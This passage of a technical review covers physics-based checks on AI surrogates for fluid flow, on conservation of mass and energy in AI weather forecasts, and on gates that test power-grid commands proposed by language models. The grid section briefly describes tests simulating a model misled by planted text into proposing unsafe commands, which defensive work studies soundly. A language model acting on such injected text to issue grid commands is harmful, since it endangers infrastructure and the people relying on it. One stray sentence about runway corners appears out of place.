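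The gate avoids the problem with minimization because a network trained on reference flows sets the direction of the change, and the residual only limits its size. But the percentages compare the gated correction with no correction. In about half the trials, the gate shortened the correction because the full one would have raised the residual. Full corrections also tended to reduce the error, so the gate may have prevented some useful changes.

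### A tolerance that grows with the errors

The guarantee for the conformal tolerance that Gopakumar and colleagues set covers residuals, not errors. In one experiment, they tested a surrogate for fluid flow on starting conditions like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones. Its error was about 35 times as large in the unfamiliar conditions, but the share of residuals within the tolerance was nearly the same, at 95.6% compared with 95.4% in the familiar conditions.

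The rates match because each test was calibrated on cases from the same range of conditions. If all the residuals become ten times as large, recalibration makes the tolerance ten times as large too, and about 95% of predictions still pass. The guarantee holds, but an engineer who recalibrates for every new set of conditions will not see the alarm rate rise when residuals grow. If the engineer kept the tolerance from familiar conditions, the guarantee would not hold in the new ones, but a rise in the alarm rate could then show that residuals had grown.

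The method can flag single cells or reject a whole simulation. For a whole simulation, it divides the residual in each cell by that cell's typical variation and takes the largest result. Fluid flow has separate residuals for mass and momentum, and Gopakumar and colleagues suggest rejecting predictions that exceed both tolerances. Surrogate models of plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) can have five residuals. Each involves different quantities, so the pattern of violations may indicate which predicted quantity is wrong.

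On one graphics processor, the calibrated check raised evaluation time from 25 to 34 seconds for fluid flow and from 40 to 82 seconds for plasma. An ensemble took 147 seconds for fluid flow and 235 seconds for plasma.

NeuroForge calibrates its error bands using reference flows, so they cover the true error. With a target of 90%, they contained the true pressure about 90% of the time. However, their width depends on the disagreement among the five networks, not on the residual.

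### Calling a solver when errors build up

A steady flow needs only one prediction, but a surrogate for a changing flow uses each prediction as input for the next, so errors accumulate. The residual at a single step can fail to show this accumulated error. Suppose a model of a cooling cup of tea predicts a temperature that is 5 degrees too high at noon. If its predictions then fall at exactly the right rate for the temperatures it predicts, every later step has a residual of zero, even though the predicted temperature is still too high.

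Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, therefore keep a running average. At each step t they divide the size of the residual by the size of the solution to get rₜ, and update an estimate η:

ηₜ = a rₜ + (1 − a) ηₜ₋₁.

With a = 0.1, an earlier estimate of 0.05 and a new value of 0.15 give an updated estimate of 0.06. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a classical solver runs in place of the surrogate for a fixed number of steps, such as ten, and then the surrogate resumes. The threshold falls over time because the solutions in these tests fade.

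The solver starts from the surrogate's latest prediction, so it inherits the accumulated error. It still helps because ANCHOR works on dissipative systems, in which friction or diffusion smooths out differences. Apart from an error in the overall average, the error E obeys roughly

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − λΔt) Eₜ + Δt‖Rₜ‖,

where Δt is the length of a step, λ is the rate at which differences fade and Rₜ is the residual. While the solver runs, the residual is close to zero and the old error shrinks. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so the solver could carry a wrong state further from the truth. Roy and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

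The table gives the computing time for one example of each of four problems.

| Problem | Solver alone | Surrogate alone | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid motion), 1D | 0.15 s | 0.05 s | 0.22 s |
| Separation of a mixture into two phases, 2D | 3.2 s | 0.08 s | 1.0 s |
| Heat conduction, 3D | 2.7 s | 0.18 s | 1.1 s |
| Fluid flow, 2D | 1,488 s | 0.9 s | 817 s |

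On the one-dimensional problem, ANCHOR was slower than the solver whose use it was meant to reduce. On two-dimensional fluid flow, it took 45% less time than the solver but about 900 times as long as the surrogate. Across the problems, it reduced the surrogate's largest error by roughly 30–70%. Lowering the threshold faster reduces the error further but requires more solver calls.

Roy and colleagues report correlations of about 0.99 between their estimate and the true error. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares two curves over time within a single simulation. Both curves mostly rise, and any steadily rising quantity would correlate well with a steadily growing error. The correlations also don't measure whether the same estimate means a similar error in different simulations, which an engineer needs to know to choose a threshold.

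### Correcting a prediction by solving for its error

The residual can also be used to calculate the error directly. Take the matrix with entries 1 and 0.01 again, and a prediction with an error of (1, 1), which gives a residual of (1, 0.01). Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the prediction in the direction that lowers the squared residual fastest, can remove the first error in one step. This cuts the size of the residual by 99%, but the second error only falls from 1 to 0.9999, and halving it would take almost 7,000 steps. Solving Ae = r instead gives both errors at once.

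Krasowski, Klausen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in PINNs*, use this idea to map the error of physics-informed neural networks, each of which learns the solution of one equation by training on that equation's residual. For a linear equation, the error obeys the same equation as the solution, with the residual as the source term. They solve this equation on a grid to get the error's size and sign at every point.

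For well-trained networks, these maps were far more accurate than the usual method, which is to solve the original equation on the same grid and subtract the network's prediction. Suppose the solution has size 1, the network is wrong by 0.01, and the grid method makes a relative error of 1%. Solving the original equation then gives an uncertainty of 0.01, as large as the network's error, while solving for the error directly gives an uncertainty of only 0.0001. However, computing the residuals makes the method slower than solving the original equation on that grid. The tests also covered only simple linear equations, with networks built to satisfy the boundary and starting conditions exactly. If a prediction were wrong at the boundary, the calculation would also need the error there.

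For nonlinear equations, dividing the residual by the slope gives only an approximate error. If the equation is u² = 2 and the prediction is 1.5, the residual is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 and the slope of u² is 3, so the estimated error is −0.083. Adding this to the prediction gives 1.417, which is off by 0.002, compared with 0.086 for the original prediction. But from a prediction of 0.1, the same method gives 10.05, which is much further from the solution.

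*Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (Singh, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the equations are sufficiently stable and smooth, one such correction leaves an error of at most a constant times the square of the original error. Singh and colleagues calculate these corrections in advance and train a second model to predict them. In a search for better insulating parts for buildings, this cut the computing time from 178 hours with the full simulation to 18 minutes. But the method provides no run-time check, because it doesn't compute the residual of each new prediction.

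Solving the error equation exactly would still leave the problem with NeuroForge's grid. In the one-number example, the reference flow has a residual of 0.2, so the calculation would change a perfect prediction by −0.2. Jabbary and Ghanavati contrast this with PhysicsCorrect, an earlier method that solves a linear approximation of the error equation at each time step. Its developers report up to 100-fold reductions in error. In PhysicsCorrect, the surrogate and the equations use the same grid, so the true solution has a residual close to zero. Correction also needs a prediction close enough to the solution for the linear approximation to hold. Jiang and colleagues add that PhysicsCorrect can perform worse when the equations are ill-conditioned, meaning that some large errors barely affect the residual.

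Jiang and colleagues instead train a network to predict the correction, with the map of residuals as an input. After each correction they recompute the residuals and repeat. This produced the most accurate predictions in most of their tests and took 0.19 seconds for a sequence of 20 flow images. Methods that searched for a smaller residual took 44 to 251 seconds, and on ill-conditioned problems they often ended with small residuals and large errors.

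NeuroForge's correction network also received the residuals as an input, but it worked just as well when Jabbary and Ghanavati replaced them with zeros. One possible reason for the different results is that NeuroForge's network receives the residuals only once, before it starts correcting. Another is that its residuals include the part that is nonzero even for the correct flow.

### Residuals designed to bound the error

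The form of the equation can also determine whether a small residual implies a small error. For example, suppose a wall has two layers of equal thickness, the second conducts heat ten times as well as the first, and the outer surfaces are at 0 and 11 degrees. In a steady state, the temperature follows a straight line within each layer, so a check at points inside the layers tests only whether the lines are straight. A prediction with straight lines that meet at 5 degrees passes with a residual of zero. The correct temperature where the layers meet is 10 degrees, the only value at which the heat flow is the same in both layers. At 5 degrees, the heat flow in the second layer would be 12 times that in the first.

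Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2026), in *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations*, avoid this by having the surrogate predict the heat flow as well as the temperature, in a form that cannot jump between layers. The residual then has two parts: whether the predicted heat flow matches the temperature gradient, and whether heat balances. For linear equations of this kind,

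c‖e‖² ≤ ‖r‖² ≤ C‖e‖²,

with positive constants c and C that do not depend on the fineness of the grid. A residual of size 0.01 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.01/√c. The error here includes errors in the heat flow and in the temperature gradient, so a prediction with accurate temperatures but wrong gradients does not count as accurate.

For nonlinear equations, the bound generally holds only near the correct solution. Qiu and colleagues prove the bound for some chemical reactions, for diffusion whose strength depends on the solution, and for strongly stretched elastic materials. For the reactions and one type of diffusion, it holds for predictions at any fixed distance from the solution, though its constants may depend on that distance. For the elastic materials, it holds only near the solution and requires a stability condition that they tested numerically but did not prove in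 general.

Computing the squared residual and the gradient needed for training took between 1/500 and 1/30 as long as a full solution. The guarantee requires the surrogate to output the heat flow, so it does not cover an existing surrogate that predicts only temperatures on a grid. It also does not cover the airflow equations, for which NeuroForge's residual can rank predictions but cannot put an upper limit on their error.

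## AI weather forecasts tested for conservation of mass and energy

AI weather models usually report the state of the atmosphere every six hours, on grids with only 13 or 37 vertical levels. A front can travel a couple of hundred kilometres in six hours, so successive outputs are too far apart in time to test the equations of motion cell by cell, as the airflow check does. Using totals for the whole atmosphere avoids this problem, because air that leaves one cell enters another and the flows between cells cancel.

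### What should stay constant and what should balance

The total mass of dry air (everything in the air except water) should stay the same throughout a forecast. *Dry mass versus total mass conservation in the IFS* explains that the total mass including water can change slightly, because evaporation adds water and rain and snow remove it. The change in the atmosphere's water should equal evaporation minus precipitation. The atmosphere's energy, which includes heat, the energy of motion and the heat stored in water vapour, should change only by the amount that passes through the top of the atmosphere and the Earth's surface.

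Some relations should also nearly hold at each place. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the Earth's rotation deflects air on its way towards low pressure. The speed at which the two effects balance is

wind speed = (g/f) × slope,

where g is gravity, f depends on latitude and the slope is that of a surface of equal pressure. At 45 degrees latitude, a surface that rises by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres goes with a wind of about 9.5 metres per second. A forecast of 20 metres per second there would have wind and pressure out of balance. Real storms also break this balance, so some imbalance is normal.

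A second local balance links temperature and height. Air expands as it warms, so the layer between the 850 and 500 hectopascal pressure levels gets about 15.5 metres thicker for each degree of warming. If a forecast warms the layer by one degree without thickening it, at least one of the two values is wrong.

### From a forecast grid to a drift rate

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, set out formulas for testing these relations. To find the mass of dry air:

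1. Divide the surface pressure in each cell by gravity, which gives the mass of air above each square metre. For a pressure of 100,000 pascals, this is about 10,200 kilograms.
2. Subtract the water vapour in the column, for example 25 kilograms.
3. Multiply by the area of the cell and add up all the cells. On a latitude–longitude grid, a cell at 60 degrees has half the area of one at the equator.
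4. Repeat for each time in the forecast and fit a straight line to the totals.
5. Divide the slope of the line by the starting total, to get a drift in per cent per day.

If the total starts at 100 and the line falls by 0.02 a day, the drift is −0.02% per day. For water and energy, whose totals can change naturally, the method subtracts the drift over the same dates in ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a conventional model. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5. If the water total rises by 0.3% a day in a forecast and by 0.1% a day in ERA5, the drift is 0.2% per day.

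### Ten-day forecasts compared

Kasteleyn and colleagues applied the formulas to one 240-hour forecast from each day of 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks trained on past weather. NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a conventional solver, and HRES is ECMWF's conventional high-resolution forecast. The last column of the table gives the mismatch between wind and pressure at 240 hours, minus the mismatch in ERA5.

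| Forecast | Dry air, % per day | Water, % per day | Energy, % per day | Extra wind–pressure mismatch, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 | 2.1 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 | 1.8 |
| FuXi | no humidity data | no humidity data | no humidity data | 28.8 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 | −0.5 |
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 | 0.2 |

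Over ten days, GraphCast loses about 0.03% of its dry air, which lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals. Its water content also rises by 1.8% relative to ERA5, while Pangu-Weather's falls by 2.7%. Pangu-Weather loses 0.0175% of its total energy a day, which is equivalent to cooling the whole atmosphere by nearly half a degree in ten days. The percentage is small because most of the total is heat measured from absolute zero.

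The conventional forecast, HRES, does not consistently conserve mass and energy better than the AI models. It keeps its dry air mass almost constant, but it loses 1% of its water relative to ERA5, and its energy drifts about four times as fast as GraphCast's. An energy-drift tolerance strict enough to reject GraphCast would also reject HRES.

NeuralGCM's near-zero drift in dry air is weak evidence that it conserves mass, because the public archive of its forecasts doesn't include surface pressure. Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's surface pressure instead, so most of the mass they added up came from ERA5. The same substitution changed the drift in HRES very little, but HRES has almost no drift to begin with, so this test can't show whether the substitution would hide a larger drift. NeuralGCM's water and energy results depend much less on surface pressure.

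Where a model supplies only sea-level pressure, the surface pressure is estimated using a standard temperature profile. On HRES, this estimate raised the apparent drift in the first 12 hours from 0.0004% to 0.0144% per day, more than the 0.0091% reported for GraphCast over the same period. After 240 hours the difference had disappeared. The pressure estimate alone could therefore cause a false alarm in a check on the first half day of a forecast.

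Of the three totals, only dry air can be checked in this way before anyone uses the forecast. Calculating the water and energy drifts requires ERA5 data for the days being forecast, and those data do not exist when the forecast is made. A live check on water would have to compare the change in total water with the evaporation and precipitation predicted by the model, which many models do not output.

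### Reference data that breaks the same laws

ERA5 does not conserve these quantities exactly either. Each time ECMWF merges new observations into the record, the adjustment can add or remove air, water or energy. In *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) found that the error in ERA5's water budget is only about one order of magnitude smaller than global precipitation. A version of FuXi that they trained on ERA5 had water-budget errors of a similar size.

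Conventional models can also violate conservation laws. In *Fixing water and energy budget imbalances in the Integrated Forecasting System*, Becker, Rackow and colleagues traced an artificial source of water in ECMWF's model. It supplied 4.6% of all precipitation in simulations with a 9-kilometre grid, and 10.7% in a 4-kilometre version that also handled storms differently. About half of it came from a numerical step that can produce small negative amounts of cloud or rain, which the software then sets to zero. For example, if one cell gets −1 instead of 0 and its neighbour gets 1 too much, the total is still right, but setting the −1 to 0 adds one unit of water to the atmosphere.

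A check on an AI forecast therefore needs a tolerance above zero, and a violation may come from the training data or from how the check computes the total. For local balances, an unusually small residual can also indicate a problem. After ten days, the temperature–height mismatch was smaller in all four AI forecasts than in ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to the models blurring small features, including some natural departures from balance. A blurred forecast would more easily pass a check that rejected only large mismatches.

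Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found the same problem when they combined four local balances into a score from 0 to 1. ERA5 scored about 0.55, while Pangu-Weather stayed at 0.63 through day 15. They treat a score well above ERA5's as a sign of overly constrained motion, so a check based on this score would need both an upper and a lower limit.

### Correcting a forecast instead of rejecting it

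A weather service that rejects an AI forecast may have to wait for a conventional one. Repair keeps the AI forecast and adjusts it until the totals obey the law. Sha and colleagues built four corrections into FuXi, which run in this order after every six-hour step:

1. Set negative amounts of water and rain to zero.
2. Adjust the humidity of the lower atmosphere so that the mass of dry air equals its starting value.
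3. Multiply the rain in every cell by one factor, so that the water budget closes.
4. Adjust the temperature everywhere so that the energy budget closes.

In keeping the mass of dry air constant, the second step also keeps the total water constant. Sha and colleagues add up the air between fixed pressures of 1,000 and 1 hectopascals everywhere, so the total mass of air in their formula can't change. If the dry part is constant, the water must be too. The real amount of water in the atmosphere can rise or fall over several days, so this step enforces a law that is only approximately true.

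For the third step, let E be the total evaporation over the six hours and ΔM the increase in the atmosphere's water. The total precipitation should be

P* = E − ΔM.

The correction multiplies the rain in every cell by P*/P, where P is the total rain the model predicted and P* is the total that would conserve water. For example, if 10 units of water evaporate and the amount in the air doesn't change, 10 units should fall as rain. If the model predicts 12, the correction multiplies every cell's rain by 10/12.

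If all 10 units really fall in the western half of the world but the model puts all 12 in the eastern half, the correction reduces the 12 to 10 and leaves them in the east. The total is then exactly right, but all the rain is in the wrong half.

A correction can make a forecast worse. If the model predicts 9 units of rain in the west and 3 in the east, the correction changes them to 7.5 and 2.5. The sum of the squared errors rises from 10 to 12.5 because the correction removes more rain from the west, where the forecast was already slightly too low. The correction factor also depends on the model's evaporation, so if that is 10% too high, a correct rain forecast becomes 10% too high.

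### What the corrections did to the forecasts

Sha and colleagues trained one version of FuXi with all four corrections and one with none, and tested both on forecasts for 2020 and 2021. The corrections reduced violations of dry-air mass conservation by 80–95%. They also reduced the energy imbalance from around 10¹⁶ watts to around 10⁹ watts, and the remainder was due to rounding error.

The correction clearly improved rain forecasts. It largely removed the persistent drizzle that the uncorrected version predicted in dry places such as Antarctica and the Sahel. On a score that groups conditions into dry, light rain and heavy rain, the uncorrected version was about 20% worse than HRES in the first two days. The corrected version was only slightly worse than HRES up to day 3, and 5–7% better after that.

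According to their results section, the corrected version improved on HRES by 5–7% for rain, typically 5% for other variables and up to 10% for humidity. In their conclusion, they attribute these gains to the corrections, but the uncorrected version also beat HRES for most variables other than rain, so the corrections themselves added less. For pressure, temperature and wind, the benefit of the corrections became visible after about day 4 and grew with time. The corrections did not reduce the blurring of small features.

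These gains also don't show that repairing a finished forecast makes it more accurate. The corrections were active during training, and Sha and colleagues say a model has to be retrained to use them. Their explanation for the better rain forecasts involves the effect in the two-halves example. When the model predicts too much drizzle, the correction also reduces the heavy rain elsewhere, which usually increases the training error, so training pushes the model to stop predicting the excess drizzle.

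The first correction, which removes negative values, may also explain part of the improvement. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) describe an AI model that ECMWF runs operationally. They added a final layer that prevents negative rain but enforces no conservation law. This greatly reduced drizzle and improved rain forecasts by up to 12%. Without such a layer, a network has to output exactly zero in dry places, because training penalizes it for values slightly below zero as well as slightly above. With the layer, any negative value becomes zero rain. Sha and colleagues tested the four corrections only together, against a model with none, so their experiment can't separate the effect of closing the water budget from that of removing negative values.

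Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026), in *WIND*, tested a way to correct a diffusion model's forecasts without retraining it. At each noise-removal step, they steered the forecast towards the correct mass of dry air. Without steering, the mass in a four-year simulation began to drift after about 200 days, but with steering it stayed on target. Over 14 days, steering made the forecasts neither better nor worse, and rain forecasts did not improve. Steering also controls only the global total, so air can still appear in one region and vanish in another.

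Becker and colleagues offer evidence that a repair can help in a conventional model, which needs no training. Their correction cut the artificial source of water to about 0.1% of precipitation, and the average error against rain gauges fell by 2–3%. The correction estimates where the errors in the water are largest and makes bigger changes there, rather than applying a single factor to the whole world, but it guarantees only the global total.

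### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested whether Pangu-Weather's violations were larger on days when its forecasts were worse. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the 240-hour forecast error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface and in the temperature at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 kilometres up.

| Measure | Error in height | Error in temperature |
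|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Water drift | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Energy drift | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Wind–pressure mismatch | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Temperature–height mismatch | 0.05 | 0.09 |

These correlations are all weak, and the water and energy drifts barely help identify bad forecasts. In the airflow tests, the correlation between residual and error ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. The results come from a single model, but there is good reason to expect the same from others, because a forecast can put a storm 500 kilometres too far east and still conserve air, water and energy perfectly and keep its winds in balance with its pressures. Errors of this kind grow from small uncertainties in the starting conditions. Garg and colleagues estimate that errors double every 33 to 37 hours, and that from day 1 onwards about half or more of the error is common to all ten models they compared.

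Garg and colleagues found a similar result when they ran the ten models from 30 starting dates and compared them. FuXi and FengWu, another neural network, were among the three most accurate at most forecast lengths for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. Yet FuXi scored only about 0.02 and FengWu about 0.01 on a measure of how steady the total kinetic energy stays, where 1 means no drift and 0 means that the energy has halved or doubled over the forecast. Most of the others scored above 0.84. Kinetic energy isn't conserved by itself, because the atmosphere constantly converts heat into motion and back, but its global total should not halve in two weeks.

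The two findings are compatible because the broad pattern of high and low pressure dominates the height error, while the energy drift appears mainly at smaller scales. A user who needs only the broad pattern would lose a good forecast if a check rejected FuXi for its energy drift. A wind farm operator who needs wind speeds for the second week would have more reason to reject the forecast.

Models can also misrepresent how one process leads to another, which checks of global totals and local balances don't test. Lassen and colleagues used 772 winter dates in ERA5 to find which earlier patterns of large atmospheric waves predict how the circulation around the Arctic will develop. They then tested whether Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu reproduce those relationships. Each model departed from them differently, and the usual error scores did not reveal the differences. Such a test needs many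 forecasts, so it can help in choosing a model but can't check an individual forecast.

### What weather services do

ECMWF enforces some physical limits in its operational AI forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues describe a final layer that prevents negative rain and keeps related amounts consistent. For example, rain from convection (rising warm air) can't exceed total rain, which it often did in the previous version. These limits are part of the model, so they change the output without raising an alarm. Moldovan and colleagues state that they did not consider conservation of mass or energy.

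None of these studies shows that any weather service checks its operational AI forecasts for conservation. They don't cover later versions of ECMWF's model or most other services' practices, so such checks may exist.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Calculating all nine of Kasteleyn and colleagues' measures took between about 50 seconds and 3.6 minutes per ten-day forecast on 16 processor cores. ECMWF's AI model takes about 2.5 minutes to produce a forecast of that length on one graphics processor. A check on dry air alone would need only surface pressure and humidity. The weak correlations are a stronger reason not to reject individual forecasts this way, though the same totals could still reveal drift in a long simulation or a fault in a new version of a model.

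## Grid commands tested in a simulated network before they are carried out

Unlike a weather forecast, a command to a power grid changes the system it concerns. Opening one switch can push power onto a line that is too weak to carry it. A check on such commands has to predict how the grid would respond before the command reaches any equipment.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system for checking grid actions proposed by a language model. The model plans a series of actions, such as opening a switch, connecting a battery or cutting some customers' demand. The software tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid, where a power-flow calculation finds the voltage at every point and the power on every line. If the plan doesn't improve the simulated grid, the software undoes it and the model plans again. Four of the six language models tested solved every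 test problem, and the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. But the same simulator was used to judge whether a problem was solved, so these percentages don't show how often the plans would work on a real grid.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, separates proposing from releasing more strictly. The language model has no direct access to equipment, and it must express each proposal as one of four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut a stated share of the demand at one place, or do nothing. A fixed rule with no language model in it then tests the predicted result. It releases the command only if all of these hold:

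- The grid stays in one piece and the power-flow equations have a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays within its limits.
- Cuts to demand, both in total and for critical customers, stay within set amounts.

If the simulation shows that a command would break any limits, the software sends nothing to the grid, lists those limits and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

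*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) applies a similar test to a controller that learned by trial and error, rather than to a language model. If an action would overload a line, the software searches a short list of safer actions for the one that changes the fewest controls.

### A valid command that overloads a line

Engineers call the points where lines, generators and customers connect buses. The voltage at each bus rises and falls many times a second, and its angle θ measures how far it runs ahead of the voltage elsewhere. On a line without resistance, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is

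fᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the sizes of the two voltages and bᵢⱼ depends on the line. TwinGridShield uses a common simplification called DC power flow. It sets every voltage to its nominal value of 1 and replaces the sine of a small angle by the angle itself, which leaves

fᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

At each bus, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves along the lines:

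pᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ.

These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them in one step.

An example network has three buses, with a line between each pair and b = 10 megawatts per degree for every line. Customers at bus 3 use 120 megawatts. The generator at bus 1 supplies 30 megawatts and the generator at bus 2 supplies 90. The line from bus 1 to bus 3 has a rating of 70 megawatts, and the other two have ratings of 100. The angles at buses 1, 2 and 3 are then 5, 7 and 0 degrees, and the line from bus 1 to bus 3 carries 50 megawatts.

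Now a language model proposes raising the first generator to 105 megawatts. The generator can produce up to 150, so the command names real equipment and a permitted value. The second generator drops to 15 megawatts to keep supply equal to demand. With the angle at bus 3 still set to zero, the balances at the other two buses are

10(θ₁ − θ₂) + 10θ₁ = 105 and 10(θ₂ − θ₁) + 10θ₂ = 15.

The solution is θ₁ = 7.5 and θ₂ = 4.5 degrees. The line from bus 1 to bus 3 would carry 75 megawatts, 5 more than its rating, so the rule blocks the command. If the model proposed 75 megawatts instead of 105, the line would carry 65 megawatts and the rule would release the command.

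The simplified equations leave out power losses, differences in voltage, and reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltages. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, point out that a generator schedule computed this way never satisfies the full equations. They estimated the smallest change that would fix this on a public set of test grids. On average, operators would have to adjust generators with 15.6% of the total capacity, and the corrected schedule would cost 1.10% more than one computed from the full equations.

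The simplification can also give wrong loadings for lines near their limits. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of equations on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. The simplified line loadings were widely scattered around the correct ones, both below and above the lines' ratings. Even the full equations describe only a steady state. They can't establish that a grid will remain stable after a disturbance (*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, 2026).

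### No unsafe releases, scored by the check's own model

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard simulated grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. A program chose the proposed commands at random, with no language model involved. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, the program imitated a model misled by planted text. It had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe command in each of these trials, and it proposed 421 in total.

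A check that only tested whether commands were well formed released all 421 unsafe commands, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210. TwinGridShield released none and blocked no safe commands. Over all 1,000 trials, it blocked 461 commands, of which 330 would have overloaded a line and 66 would have cut off part of the grid.

However, Rafy labelled the commands safe or unsafe using the same equations, grid data and ratings as the check. If the code follows its rule, it must block every command labelled unsafe, however inaccurate the equations or data are. Suppose the line from bus 1 to bus 3 can carry only 56 megawatts, not the recorded 70. Raising the first generator to 75 megawatts would put 65 megawatts on the line and overload it. The check would still release the command, and the scoring would count it as safe, because both use the recorded 70. Rafy acknowledges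 that releasing no unsafe commands shows only that the code follows its rule.

In a second experiment, the check kept its original data while Rafy changed the demand or the line ratings used for scoring. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the check released.

| Size of error | Demand differs from the readings | True line ratings below the recorded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
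| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The demand at each bus was too high or too low by a random amount up to the stated size, so the errors partly cancelled in the line flows, whereas every rating was wrong by the full amount in the dangerous direction. These percentages also depend on how close the lines were to their limits. The 14-bus grid comes without suitable ratings, so Rafy set each one at 35% above the line's normal flow or at 25 megawatts, whichever was higher.

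Engineers could make the check stricter by using ratings below the recorded ones, but Rafy didn't measure how many safe commands that would block. Computing time is not an obstacle on a grid this small, where the median check took 0.18 milliseconds and 95% of checks took 0.44 milliseconds or less.

### False data shared by the agent and the check

Rafy's second experiment used random or uniform errors. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines what happens when someone falsifies the data that both the proposer and the check rely on. Both can then wrongly classify an unsafe command as safe, so their agreement is not extra evidence of safety.

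The setting is a local grid with many solar systems. Solar power raises the voltage of the lines it feeds into, so the operator limits how much each system may export. A request to relax some of these limits is safe if every voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value.

Local grids have few sensors, so the operator has to estimate most voltages. A state estimator combines sensor readings, reports from solar installations and demand forecasts, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The ordinary check adds the predicted voltage rise to the estimated voltage and rejects the request if the total exceeds 1.05 times the nominal voltage or if the estimate fits the measurements poorly.

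An attacker who controls the solar systems' reports can falsify them so that they agree with each other. Few other measurements cover the same quantities, so the estimate shifts to match the false reports and the residuals hardly change. Incorrect runway corners that match another pose also leave small residuals.

Xia tested this on a simulated 123-bus grid with 26 solar systems. Xia used one simulation in place of the real grid to determine whether each request was safe. The check used a separate model built from the operator's records, so the scoring could expose errors in that model. To make the test difficult, Xia chose 1,654 requests that would all bring the highest voltage close to the limit. Every safe request left that voltage within about 1% of the limit.

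With correct data, the ordinary check approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. With falsified reports, it approved 95% of unsafe requests, and 83% of those that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%. Collecting the solar systems' voltages again and comparing them with the estimate barely helped, because the attacker controlled those readings too.

With a stricter limit, 0.5% lower, the check rejected 51% of safe requests and, under tampering, still approved 71% of unsafe ones. With the limit 1% lower, it rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of unsafe ones.

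### Testing the safety claim directly

Xia's gate takes readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. It picks the four metered points where the request should raise the voltage most, and requires at each of them that

y + Δ ≤ 1.05,

where y is the meter reading and Δ is the predicted rise. It also applies the ordinary check, and it carries out a small test action before approving the whole request.

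Suppose the true voltage at one point is 1.040, false reports have lowered the estimate to 1.030, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.018. The ordinary check predicts 1.048 and approves the request. The new test uses an accurate meter's reading of 1.040, so it predicts 1.058 and rejects it.

Under the same tampering, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, and none that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%. But it also rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no tampering. Most of these rejections come from the limited accuracy of the meters, whose constant errors are typically about 0.3%. The meter test, without the test action, rejected 56% of safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that ended 0.75–1% below it. Ordinary requests end further from the limit, so they would rarely cause a false alarm.

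The test also limits how bad an approved request can be. If the meter reads too high by e and the model underestimates the rise by η, the voltage after the action is

(y − e) + (Δ + η) ≤ 1.05 − e + η.

If a meter reads 0.003 too low (e = −0.003) and the predicted rise is 0.001 too small, the voltage could therefore reach 1.054. The estimated voltage doesn't appear in this bound, so falsifying it can't make an approved request worse. But the bound covers only the metered points, and it still depends on the predicted rise.

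### Why the same readings did less inside the estimate

An operator could instead add the four meter readings to the state estimator and run the ordinary check on the new estimate. Xia compared the two uses at settings meant to reject equal shares of safe requests. Testing the readings directly let through 8.4% of unsafe requests, while adding them to the estimate let through 31.9%. (The 8.4% is higher than the earlier 3.1% because these settings were chosen to reject fewer safe requests.)

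The estimator weighs the meter readings as four more measurements alongside the solar systems' reports, whose stated accuracy is similar. At the metered points, adding the readings typically undid only 16% of the shift caused by the false reports. In the example, the estimate would rise from 1.030 to 1.0316. Adding the predicted rise of 0.018 gives 1.0496, so the command would still pass the check. The false reports can't outweigh the meter in the direct test.

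Another option is to compare the meter readings with the estimate and raise an alarm if they disagree. This check approved 58% of unsafe requests, because a small change in the estimate is enough to get a request under the limit, and ordinary meter error can hide that change.

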